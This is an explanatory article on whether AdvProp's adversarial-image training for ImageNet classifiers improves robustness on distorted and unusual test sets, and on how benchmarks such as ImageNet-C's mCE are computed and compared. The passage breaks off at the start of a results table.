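# Do ImageNet gains from training on adversarial images carry over to other kinds of images, and how should models be compared on distorted test sets?

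## Test sets, adversarial training and how the scores are computed

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers, programs that name the main object in a picture. The standard version has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, plus 50,000 validation images for measuring accuracy. For each image, a classifier outputs one score per class. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class scores highest, and top-1 error is the share for which it doesn't. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the five highest-scoring classes.

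A network with high ImageNet accuracy can still fail on a blurred photograph, a painting or an odd view of a familiar object, so researchers have built harder test sets with the same classes. In 2019, Xie, Tan and colleagues introduced AdvProp in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. AdvProp adds adversarial examples (images with small, deliberately misleading changes) to the training data. Compared with training without adversarial images, they reported a modest gain on ImageNet and larger gains on three harder test sets. They concluded from this that the networks had learned "much richer internal representations".

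### The test sets

Some of the harder test sets contain edited versions of existing images (a synthetic shift), while others contain newly collected, unmodified images (a natural shift). AdvProp uses two synthetic sets, ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet, and one natural set, ImageNet-A.

For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, ran the ImageNet validation images through 15 kinds of software distortion:

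- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C comes at five severities, so the benchmark holds 75 altered copies of the validation set. Some corruptions, such as fog, vary at random from image to image. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a "Gaussian noise" image also has slight JPEG damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions and supply four extra ones (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) counts both groups together, as 19 corruptions in ImageNet-C.

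Stylized-ImageNet came out of an argument about texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people picked one of the two, they went by shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that serves as the field's usual baseline, went by texture 77.9% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet with an algorithm called AdaIN style transfer, giving each image the style of a random painting from a set of 79,434. The local texture no longer helps to identify the object, while the overall shape mostly survives. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet reaches 92.9% top-5 accuracy on ordinary images and 16.4% on the stylised ones. The same architecture trained on stylised images reaches 79.0% on them, so the information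 needed to name the object is still there. (AdvProp's results on this set are top-1 figures, which run lower: Xie and colleagues give 8.0% for ResNet-50.)

ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unedited photographs. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo for 200 ImageNet classes, chosen so that mistaking one class for another would be a glaring error. They ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each photograph and discarded it if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They also capped each particular confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, at 15 images, and picked the final set by hand. For dragonflies, 81,413 downloads fell to 8,925 after the ResNet-50 filter, 1,452 after the cap and 80 after the hand selection. The graduate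 students who built the set estimate their own accuracy on it at about 90%, roughly what ordinary classifiers achieve on normal ImageNet images of the same classes. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, gets about 2%.

Three more natural test sets matter later:

- ImageNetV2 is a set of 10,000 new photographs for which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could; accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points.
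- ObjectNet consists of crowd-sourced photographs with controlled backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, according to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021).
- ImageNet-R, by Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries, tattoos and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.

### Corruption error and mCE

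Scores on Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet-A are plain accuracies. The ImageNet-C score is not, and it is easy to misread. Some corruptions destroy far more information than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich scale each one by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Write $E_{s,c}$ for a network's top-1 error on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Its corruption error is

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

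and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values of $CE_c$, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

Take an invented benchmark with just two corruptions. All errors are in percent.

| Corruption | AlexNet, severities 1 to 5 | Sum | New network, severities 1 to 5 | Sum | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 75, 85, 92, 98, 100 | 450 | 30, 40, 52, 67, 81 | 270 | 60 |
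| Brightness | 44, 46, 49, 53, 58 | 250 | 17, 19, 22, 26, 31 | 115 | 46 |

The new network's mCE is (60 + 46) / 2 = 53, while its actual error rate is 385 / 10 = 38.5%. An mCE of 53 means that, on average over corruption types, the network makes 53% as many errors as AlexNet. AdvProp's headline result is a fall in EfficientNet-B7's mCE from 59.4 to 52.9. The ordinary error rate will normally fall by less than those 6.5 points, because AlexNet's own error rates are below 100%.

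The scaling also gives the corruptions different weights in the mCE. In the toy example, cutting the average brightness error by one percentage point lowers the mCE by 1.0, while the same cut in noise error lowers it by about 0.56. Two networks with equal average error can therefore have different mCEs, and the two measures can rank networks differently. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both measures and warns that research groups have used slightly different processing pipelines for ImageNet-C, so small gaps between scores from different papers should be treated with some caution.

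In Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, ResNet-50 has a clean error of 23.9% and an mCE of 76.7. The mCE can exceed 100, as it does for SqueezeNet, a compact network that scores 104.4 even though its clean error (41.8%) is slightly below AlexNet's (43.5%).

mCE mixes two things: how good a network is to begin with, and how much it loses under corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative mCE as well, which subtracts the clean error from each error before dividing:

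$$\text{Relative } CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s}\left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

By this measure ResNet-50 scores 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet. It makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images because it makes fewer errors in general, and Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness itself barely changed between the two networks. AdvProp also raises accuracy on clean images, so its gains on distorted images may likewise reflect better overall accuracy rather than greater robustness. Later researchers addressed this problem with a measure called effective robustness.

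### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image with a small perturbation chosen to make a network misclassify it. The change can be too slight for a person to notice. An adversarial example is close to the worst case for one particular network, whereas ImageNet-C measures a network's average performance under distortions that don't depend on the network.

Adversarial training is the standard defence: generate such images during training and teach the network their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

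$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximisation finds the perturbation $\delta$ in an allowed set $S$ that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed image. Usually $S$ contains every perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$ (an $L_\infty$ limit). On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, $\epsilon = 4$ allows each pixel value to change by at most four levels.

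Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, approximates it by repeating one small step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. PGD moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ then returns any pixel that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value to the edge of the allowed range. The strongest setting in AdvProp's main experiments uses $\epsilon = 4$, $\alpha = 1$ and five steps. If a pixel starts at 120 and making it brighter raises the loss at every step, it reaches 124 after four steps. The fifth step takes it to 125, and the projection returns it to 124. In practice, PGD often starts from a random point inside the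 allowed range.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points and found that the runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses. They took this as evidence that PGD is close to the best possible gradient-based attack. PGD is slow because every step requires another pass through the network. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) used 30 steps per image on ImageNet, and training a ResNet-152 this way took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs.

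Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' network fell from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3% with adversarial training. The drops on ImageNet were larger. In *Feature Denoising*, with $\epsilon = 16$, ResNet-152 fell from 78.91% to 62.32%. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019), also with $\epsilon = 16$, reports drops of about 25, 22 and 20 points for ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. Summarizing the field, Xie and colleagues put the usual drop at about 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet.

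Those ImageNet figures come from large perturbations, but a small $\epsilon$ does not guarantee a small loss of clean accuracy. In the ImageNet-R study, Hendrycks and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained adversarially with $\epsilon = 4$ had a clean error of 25.1% on 200 ImageNet classes, compared with 7.9% for the normally trained version. When Xie and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B3 only on adversarial images with the same $\epsilon$, its accuracy fell by just 3.5 points. The size of the loss evidently depends a good deal on the network and the training recipe.

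Some researchers thought that the loss of accuracy on clean images might be unavoidable. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that it is unavoidable in a simple artificial problem. One input feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. Many other features each lean only very slightly towards the label, but a classifier that averages them all is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift each weak feature by twice its lean can make them all lean towards the wrong label. A classifier with clean error $\delta$ therefore has accuracy of at most $19\delta$ under attack, so one with 99% clean accuracy gets at most 19% under attack. A robust classifier has to rely on the single strong feature, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

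It is less clear how far this applies to photographs. Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when training data are scarce. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, later reduced both clean and robust error on CIFAR-10 with robust self-training. Tsipras and colleagues also argued that robust networks learn different features, which match what people see in an image more closely. AdvProp's claim about representations builds on that idea.

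### Batch normalisation

Xie and colleagues blamed the loss of clean accuracy on a mismatch between clean and adversarial images, and they looked for the fault in a component that most image networks share. Batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in *Batch Normalization* (2015), rescales the numbers inside a network during training. A network trains on small groups of images called mini-batches. For each internal feature, the layer computes the mean $\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_B^2$ over the mini-batch, and then outputs

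$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + c}} + \beta$$

where $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and training sets the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$. At test time the layer uses fixed estimates of the mean and variance from the training data, so that the output for one image does not depend on which others happen to be in the batch.

Batch normalization assumes that the images in a mini-batch come from one distribution. Suppose a feature averages 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones. In a half-and-half batch, the layer subtracts 1, which leaves the clean images centred below zero and the adversarial ones above it. The stored mean of 1 is then wrong for a test set of clean images. AdvProp adds an auxiliary batch norm, a second set of these layers that handles only adversarial images and is not used at test time. Training on clean and adversarial images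 as two distributions can be called adversarial-distribution training. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (Dong, Deng and colleagues, 2020) uses the name "adversarial distributional training" for a different method, which learns a distribution of perturbations around each image.

### From image file to network input

Photographs come in many sizes, but a network normally takes a square of fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual way of fitting photographs to that square. At test time, software resizes the image so that its shorter side is about 1.15 times the crop size, then cuts out the central square. A 500 by 375 photograph becomes roughly 341 by 256, and the central 224 by 224 square keeps a little under 60% of the picture. In training, the software instead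 picks a random rectangle and stretches it to fill the square. The rectangle often covers only part of the photograph, so objects tend to look bigger in training. Touvron and colleagues calculate that, on average, an object's size at test time is about 80% of its size in training.

Test crop size alone can change a model's score. Touvron and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels and varied only the test crop. Accuracy was 65.4% at 128 pixels, 77.0% at 224, 78.4% at 288 and 76.6% at 448. Going from 224 to 288 raised accuracy by 1.4 points, twice what AdvProp added to EfficientNet-B7 on ordinary ImageNet.

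ImageNet-C gives testers less freedom over image size, because its distorted images come at a fixed size. The standard edition uses 224 pixels, and a separate edition serves Inception networks, which take larger inputs. EfficientNet-B7 trained at its native resolution of 600 by 600 pixels, but Xie and colleagues tested every model at 224 pixels on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet "for a fair comparison". They also claimed the best results only among models trained without the test distortions or any images beyond ImageNet's 1.28 million.

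Two questions about AdvProp remain. The first is whether its gains show that the networks learned something more general about objects or only became less sensitive to certain kinds of distortion. The second is whether the comparisons behind those gains are fair, given the fixed image size and the models left out.

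## The case that adversarial images teach richer representations

If Xie and colleagues were right that a mismatch between clean and adversarial images caused the loss of clean accuracy, a network that handled the two kinds separately might still learn something useful from the adversarial images without becoming less accurate on clean ones.

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained ResNet-152 on clean and adversarial images mixed in the same mini-batches. Under a 2,000-step PGD attack with $\epsilon = 16$, the network classified 20.9% of images correctly. When they removed the clean images from training, the figure rose to 39.2%. They suspected batch normalisation was the cause, so they restored the clean images and gave each kind of image its own batch-norm layers. Accuracy under attack was then 38.3%. Using the batch-norm layers for clean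 images, a network trained this way also scored 79.3% on ordinary ImageNet, 0.4 points above standard training. This gain was a side result in a paper about resisting attacks, whereas AdvProp aims to raise clean accuracy.

### Adversarial images first, clean images second

Most of the AdvProp experiments use EfficientNets, a family of image networks numbered B0 to B7. Each successive network is larger, slower and more accurate, and the larger ones also take larger images. Before designing a new method, Xie and colleagues tried simply training B3 and B7 on adversarial images alone for 175 epochs (passes through the training set), then on clean images for the remaining epochs.

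B3 scored 81.7% on ImageNet with vanilla training and 78.2% when trained only on adversarial images. With the two-stage schedule, which follows adversarial training with clean training, it reached 81.5%, recovering nearly all of the loss. B7 scored 84.8% with the two-stage schedule and 84.5% with vanilla training, even though the two-stage schedule used no clean images for the first 175 epochs.

This is thin evidence by itself, since one network gained 0.3 points and the other lost 0.2. But it suggested that adversarial images need not harm a network and might help a large one. Xie and colleagues thought the schedule wasted part of the benefit, because fine-tuning on clean images can overwrite what the network learned earlier, a problem they call "catastrophic forgetting" in later tutorial slides. They instead trained on clean and adversarial images throughout.

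### How AdvProp works

Write $b$ for the main batch-norm layers, $a$ for the auxiliary ones and $\theta$ for all the other weights. These other weights, including the convolutions (the filters that detect visual patterns), serve both kinds of image. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\min_{\theta,\,b,\,a}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, b;\, x, y) + \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, a;\, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

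Each training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a mini-batch of clean images with their labels.
2. Attack the network with PGD while it uses the auxiliary layers. This produces one adversarial image for each clean one.
3. Pass the clean images through the main layers and compute their loss.
4. Pass the adversarial images through the auxiliary layers and compute their loss.
5. Add the two losses and update the weights.

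The attack goes through the auxiliary layers because they will process the resulting images. An attack on the main layers would produce images tuned to a slightly different network. The clean loss then updates $\theta$ and $b$, and the adversarial loss updates $\theta$ and $a$.

Removing the auxiliary layers at test time leaves the network the same size and speed as a vanilla one. The adversarial images never pass through the main batch-norm layers, so they can affect the final network's representations only through the shared weights.

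AdvProp needs much more computing than vanilla training, which makes one pass through the network for each mini-batch. With a five-step attack, AdvProp makes five passes to build the adversarial images and two more to learn from the clean and adversarial batches. When *Fast AdvProp* (2022) cut AdvProp to 15 epochs to match vanilla training's computing budget, accuracy dropped severely, to 66.8%. AdvProp's comparisons with vanilla training therefore use the same networks but different amounts of computing.

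### Results on ImageNet and the harder test sets

Xie and colleagues compared vanilla training with AdvProp on all eight networks. Each cell below lists the vanilla score first. All figures are percentages, and higher is better except for mCE. The ImageNet column gives AdvProp's result at the best attack strength for each network.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-A | Stylized-ImageNet |
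|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.3 → 77.6 | 70.7 → 66.2 | 6.7 → 7.1 | 13.1 → 14.6 |
| B1 | 79.2 → 79.6 | 65.1 → 60.2 | 9.0 → 10.1 | 15.0 → 16.7 |
| B2 | 80.3 → 80.5 | 64.1 → 61.4 | 10.8 → 11.8 | 16.8 → 17.8 |
| B3 | 81.7 → 81.9 | 62.9 → 57.8 | 17.9 → 18.0 | 17.8 → 21.4 |
| B4 | 83.0 → 83.3 | 60.7 → 58.6 | 26.4 → 27.9 | 20.2 → 22.5 |
| B5 | 83.7 → 84.3 | 62.3 → 56.2 | 29.4 → 34.4 | 20.8 → 24.4 |
| B6 | 84.2 → 84.8 | 60.6 → 53.6 | 34.5 → 40.6 | 20.9 → 25.9 |
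| B7 | 84.5 → 85.2 | 59.4 → 52.9 | 37.7 → 44.7 | 21.8 → 26.6 |

AdvProp improved every network on every test set. It raised B7's accuracy by 0.7 points on ImageNet, 7.0 on ImageNet-A and 4.8 on Stylized-ImageNet, and lowered its mCE by 6.5 points. The ImageNet-A gain is the most striking because those photographs are unedited, so a network that had merely become used to software distortions would have no obvious advantage on them.

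On ImageNet-A, the gain from AdvProp is at most 1.5 points for networks up to B4, then jumps to 5.0, 6.1 and 7.0 points for B5, B6 and B7. On ImageNet-C, even B0 gains 4.5 points. From B4 to B7, the vanilla networks' mCE on ImageNet-C improves only from 60.7 to 59.4, while the AdvProp networks' improves from 58.6 to 52.9. The ImageNet-C test used 224-pixel images for every network, much smaller than the images the larger ones trained on.

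The AdvProp paper contains some numerical slips. Its introduction gives B7's improvement on ImageNet-C as 9.0 points, but the scores in its results table differ by 6.5. Xie and colleagues' abstract in the 2020 conference proceedings also gives 6.5, so that is the figure to use. The results table lists Stylized-ImageNet gains of 1.7 for B4 and 4.0 for B6, but the scores differ by 2.3 and 5.0.

Comparing AdvProp's gains of 0.7 points on ImageNet and 6.5 on ImageNet-C overstates the contrast, for two reasons. First, the 6.5 is measured in mCE, not accuracy. Xie and colleagues' tutorial slides give B7's accuracy on ImageNet-C as 53.1% with vanilla training and 58.2% with AdvProp, a gain of 5.1 points. Second, a network with 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet has few errors left to remove. AdvProp removes about 4.5% of B7's errors on ImageNet, 11% on ImageNet-C, 11% on ImageNet-A and 6% on Stylized-ImageNet.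 By this measure the improvement on the harder sets is still larger, but by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 2.5, compared with seven to ten for the raw accuracy gains.

### Splitting the gains

AdvProp adds both adversarial images and an auxiliary batch norm. Xie and colleagues also trained B6 and B7 on clean and adversarial images together with a single set of batch-norm layers. They call this baseline "adversarial training", but Mądry and colleagues' method of that name uses adversarial images alone, so "mixed training" is clearer. Comparing vanilla training with mixed training shows the effect of the images, and comparing mixed training with AdvProp shows what the auxiliary layers add.

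| Network and test | Vanilla | Mixed | AdvProp | Gain from the images | Gain from the auxiliary layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B7, ImageNet | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B7, ImageNet-C (mCE) | 59.4 | 56.0 | 52.9 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| B7, ImageNet-A | 37.7 | 40.4 | 44.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| B7, Stylized-ImageNet | 21.8 | 25.1 | 26.6 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| B6, ImageNet-C (mCE) | 60.6 | 55.8 | 53.6 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
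| B6, ImageNet-A | 34.5 | 37.0 | 40.6 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| B6, Stylized-ImageNet | 20.9 | 24.7 | 25.9 | 3.8 | 1.2 |

On Stylized-ImageNet, the adversarial images alone account for more than two thirds of the gain. On ImageNet-A, the auxiliary layers account for about 60% of it. On ImageNet-C, the images and the layers contribute almost equally for B7, while the images account for two thirds of the gain for B6. These are single figures without error bars, so the exact proportions deserve little weight, but ranking the test sets by the images' share of the gain gives the same order for both networks.

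The B7 rows provide one of the better arguments for AdvProp. Mixed training and AdvProp reach almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, 85.1% and 85.2%, yet AdvProp is ahead by 3.1 points of mCE and by 4.3 points on ImageNet-A. A 0.1-point difference in accuracy on ordinary photographs can hardly explain gaps that large.

The auxiliary layers also help small networks on ordinary ImageNet. With the strongest of the main attack settings ($\epsilon = 4$), mixed training lowered B0's accuracy by about 1.1 points compared with vanilla training, and adding the auxiliary layers recovered 0.9 points. Their benefit stayed near 0.5 points up to B5, then fell to 0.3 for B6 and 0.1 for B7. Xie and colleagues think that a large network can represent both clean and adversarial images without auxiliary layers, and they note that accuracy through the main and auxiliary layers also converges as networks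 grow.

### What the auxiliary layers do

Xie and Yuille supported the mismatch hypothesis by plotting the stored means and variances for 20 internal features. The values for adversarial images clearly differed from those for clean images and were generally larger.

But AdvProp duplicates the learned scales and shifts of batch normalisation as well as its means and variances. To separate the two, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet using the same means and variances for clean and adversarial images but different scales and shifts. This model matched the AdvProp design both on clean images and under attack. When the scales and shifts were shared too, accuracy under attack fell almost to zero.

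Rebuffi and colleagues then tried layer normalisation and group normalisation, which compute statistics for each image separately. Clean and adversarial images therefore cannot affect each other's statistics, so the mismatch hypothesis predicts no problem. But accuracy under attack was poor and unstable until each kind of image had its own scale and shift. Xie and Yuille had earlier reported good results with group normalisation. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to the weaker attack in that study, which pushed images towards a randomly chosen class instead of any wrong class.

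*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, and its accuracies on clean images are directly relevant to AdvProp. At $\epsilon = 8$, clean accuracy was 88.1% when clean and adversarial images shared all batch-norm statistics and parameters. Separating only the means and variances raised it to just 89.2%. Separating only the scales and shifts raised it to 94.7%, almost the same as the 94.9% from separating both.

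Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in the plot of stored means and variances. The plot compared clean and adversarial images that had passed through different scales and shifts, which by themselves change the statistics of later layers. When they sent both kinds of image through the same scales and shifts, the statistics were nearly the same. On a normally trained network, the distance between clean and adversarial images was about the same as that between clean images and images with random noise of equal size. But the noise lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 86.6%, while the adversarial perturbation lowered it to zero.

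Zhang and colleagues propose that the network is learning two tasks, accuracy on clean images and resistance to attack, and needs a few separate parameters for each. This explanation fits both sets of experiments better than the original one. AdvProp's scores hold under either explanation, and Rebuffi and colleagues confirmed the gain on clean images in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They duplicated just one of its inputs, a learned vector of 768 numbers in a model with 86 million parameters. ImageNet accuracy rose to 83.56%, 0.92 points above standard training.

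### Attack strength, ResNets and AutoAugment

The best attack strength depends on the size of the network. B0 scored 77.6% with a one-step attack at $\epsilon = 1$ and 77.1% with a five-step attack at $\epsilon = 4$. Vanilla training gives B0 77.3%, so the stronger attack was worse than using no adversarial images. B5 scored 84.3% at all four strengths that Xie and colleagues tried, and B7 rose from 85.0% to 85.2% as the attack grew stronger. An even stronger attack, with $\epsilon = 6$ and seven steps, raised B7 to 85.3% with AdvProp but lowered its accuracy with mixed training to 85.0%.

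Xie and colleagues chose the best attack strength for each network on the same validation images they used to report ImageNet accuracy. This slightly favours AdvProp and could account for part of the 0.2 to 0.4 point gains for B0 to B4. The B7 result is more reliable because all four settings beat vanilla training by at least 0.5 points.

The exact form of the attack matters less for large networks. Xie and colleagues tried PGD without its random starting point, and also without the limit on the size of the perturbation. B7 scored 85.2% and 85.3% respectively. B3 scored 81.7% when trained with the unlimited version, the same as with vanilla training.

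ResNets are a harder test for AdvProp because mixed training hurts all of them. At $\epsilon = 4$, it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points for ResNet-50 and 1.4 points for ResNet-200. AdvProp raised ResNet-50 from 76.7% to 77.1% and ResNet-200 from 79.3% to 80.1%. ResNet-152 gained 0.8 points, compared with the 0.4 that Xie and Yuille found for the same architecture with a much stronger attack. So the improvement on clean images is not limited to EfficientNets. However, Xie and colleagues report only ordinary ImageNet accuracy for their AdvProp ResNets, so the evidence on distorted and unusual images comes entirely from EfficientNets.

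Adversarial images are also a form of data augmentation, which enlarges a training set with altered copies of its images. Xie and colleagues therefore compared AdvProp with AutoAugment, which uses an automatic search to choose edits such as rotation and shearing. With basic preprocessing, B7 scored 84.0%. AutoAugment raised this to 84.5%, AdvProp to 84.9% and the two together to 85.2%. The combined gain of 1.2 points is close to the 1.4-point sum of the separate gains, which suggests that adversarial images give a large network something that ordinary edits don't.

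Small networks show no such effect at $\epsilon = 4$. B0 scored 77.3% with AutoAugment alone and 77.1% with AutoAugment and AdvProp together, and adding AdvProp to AutoAugment did not improve B1 or B2 either. Xie and colleagues argue that a weaker attack would close the gap, and their results with $\epsilon = 1$ support this.

AutoAugment was already part of the standard training recipe, so the vanilla scores in the main results include it. Xie and colleagues also tried a finer separation, with one set of batch-norm layers for plain images, another for AutoAugment images and a third for adversarial images. B0's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 77.9%, while B6 and B7 did not change. B2 and B3 rose by 1.5 and 1.6 points, far more than any other network in the family, and Xie and colleagues do not explain why.

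AdvProp also raised the ImageNet accuracy of a new, larger network, B8, from 84.8% to 85.5%. That beat a model that had more than nine times as many parameters and had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. On ordinary ImageNet, at least, a better training method made up for having much less data.

### From test scores to representations

Xie and colleagues write that their results "suggest" AdvProp helps models generalise by letting them learn richer representations than vanilla training does. They add that these representations supply "global shape information" for Stylized-ImageNet and make the networks more robust to common corruptions. Their explanation does not mention ImageNet-A, where B7 gained most. They inferred all this from accuracy and did not inspect the features inside the networks.

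Other research, including Tsipras and colleagues' argument about robust features, made the inference reasonable. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested reliance on shape more directly. They trained ResNet-18 networks on Caltech-256, which contains photographs of 257 kinds of object, then replaced the texture of the test images by style transfer. To keep differences in ordinary accuracy from affecting the result, they counted only images that a network had classified correctly before the change.

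The vanilla network still recognised 16.8% of those images after the change. A network trained only on weak adversarial images ($\epsilon = 1$) recognised 22.1%, although its accuracy on clean images was four points lower. The difference was much larger on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes, where the vanilla network recognised 7.3% and the adversarially trained one 18.3%. Zhang and Zhu also tested a deliberately undertrained vanilla network. It did no better than the ordinary one on either stylised set, so lower clean accuracy does not explain the improvement. Maps of the pixels that most affect each prediction showed that the adversarially trained networks relied mainly on the outlines of objects.

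The argument also assumes that Stylized-ImageNet requires shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with BagNets, networks that process an image as small separate patches and cannot relate distant parts. With 9-pixel patches, a BagNet reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy when trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on stylised images, which supports the assumption. With 33-pixel patches, however, the stylised score was 48.9%, although each patch covers only about 2% of a 224-pixel image. Global shape helps on Stylized-ImageNet, but a network can classify many of the images from fairly local cues, so AdvProp's rise from 21.8% to 26.6% need not come from global shape.

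The full argument has five premises, and critics have found something to dispute in each.

| Premise | Point in dispute |
|---|---|
| Clean and adversarial images have different distributions, and mixing their statistics caused the earlier losses of accuracy. | Separate scales and shifts are enough, and the statistics hardly differ once those are equal. |
| AdvProp networks beat vanilla networks on the harder test sets in a fair comparison. | The 224-pixel test images may distort the scores of networks built for larger ones, and the claim to the best results leaves out models with extra data. |
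| The harder test sets demand abilities that the training images did not exercise directly. | Adversarial perturbations may resemble some of the ImageNet-C corruptions. |
| Gains on these sets stand for better recognition in general. | They may not extend to newly collected photographs, and the way ImageNet-A was built complicates its meaning. |
| Richer features are the best explanation for the gains. | The networks may only be less sensitive to small changes, which tests of the features themselves can check. |

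The conclusion could hold even if the first premise is false. If the gains come from separate scales and shifts, the shared convolutions still learn from both kinds of image, and the B7 scores are unchanged. The conclusion depends far more on the last premise, because several different changes inside a network could produce a higher score. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) gives one reason for caution. It found that the hidden neurons of robust networks favour neither shape nor texture strongly and mostly detect low-level features. However, it examined networks built to resist attacks, not AdvProp networks.

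Members of the AdvProp team have described the method in two ways. In tutorial slides, Xie and colleagues credit adversarial examples with "valuable & new features". Synced's *Can Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition?* (2019) quotes co-author Quoc Le, who called AdvProp a "weird trick" for reducing overfitting (fitting the training images too closely). On either account, large networks should gain most, because they have more room for new features and overfit more easily.

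Comparing AdvProp with other remedies for overfitting would help show whether adversarial images teach richer representations or only reduce overfitting. If AutoAugment raised accuracy on ImageNet-A and Stylized-ImageNet as much as AdvProp does, there would be little reason to attribute the gains to anything special about adversarial images. Xie and colleagues compared the two methods only on ordinary ImageNet.

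## Later methods built on the same idea

All of AdvProp's results on distorted and unusual images came from one team and one family of networks. Later researchers tried the idea on other networks, reduced the computation it required and changed the attack. They also used test sets that Xie and colleagues had not, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50,000 black-and-white sketches covering all 1,000 classes. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch count as natural shifts because they consist of new, unedited images, but most of these show artwork. Their results should be considered separately from those on new photographs because training on adversarial images affects the two differently.

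### Repeating AdvProp on ResNet-50

Four papers report AdvProp scores for a ResNet-50 trained on standard ImageNet. *Fast AdvProp* shares two authors with the original paper, so it is only partly independent. *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations* (Wu, Shu and colleagues, 2020) used a public implementation. *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) included AdvProp in its comparisons. *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance* (Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues, 2022) combined AdvProp's attack with its separate batch-norm layers, which amounts to the same method. Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues worked at Google, as did several of AdvProp's authors.

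Each cell gives the vanilla score and then the AdvProp score, in percent. Lower is better for ImageNet-C only.

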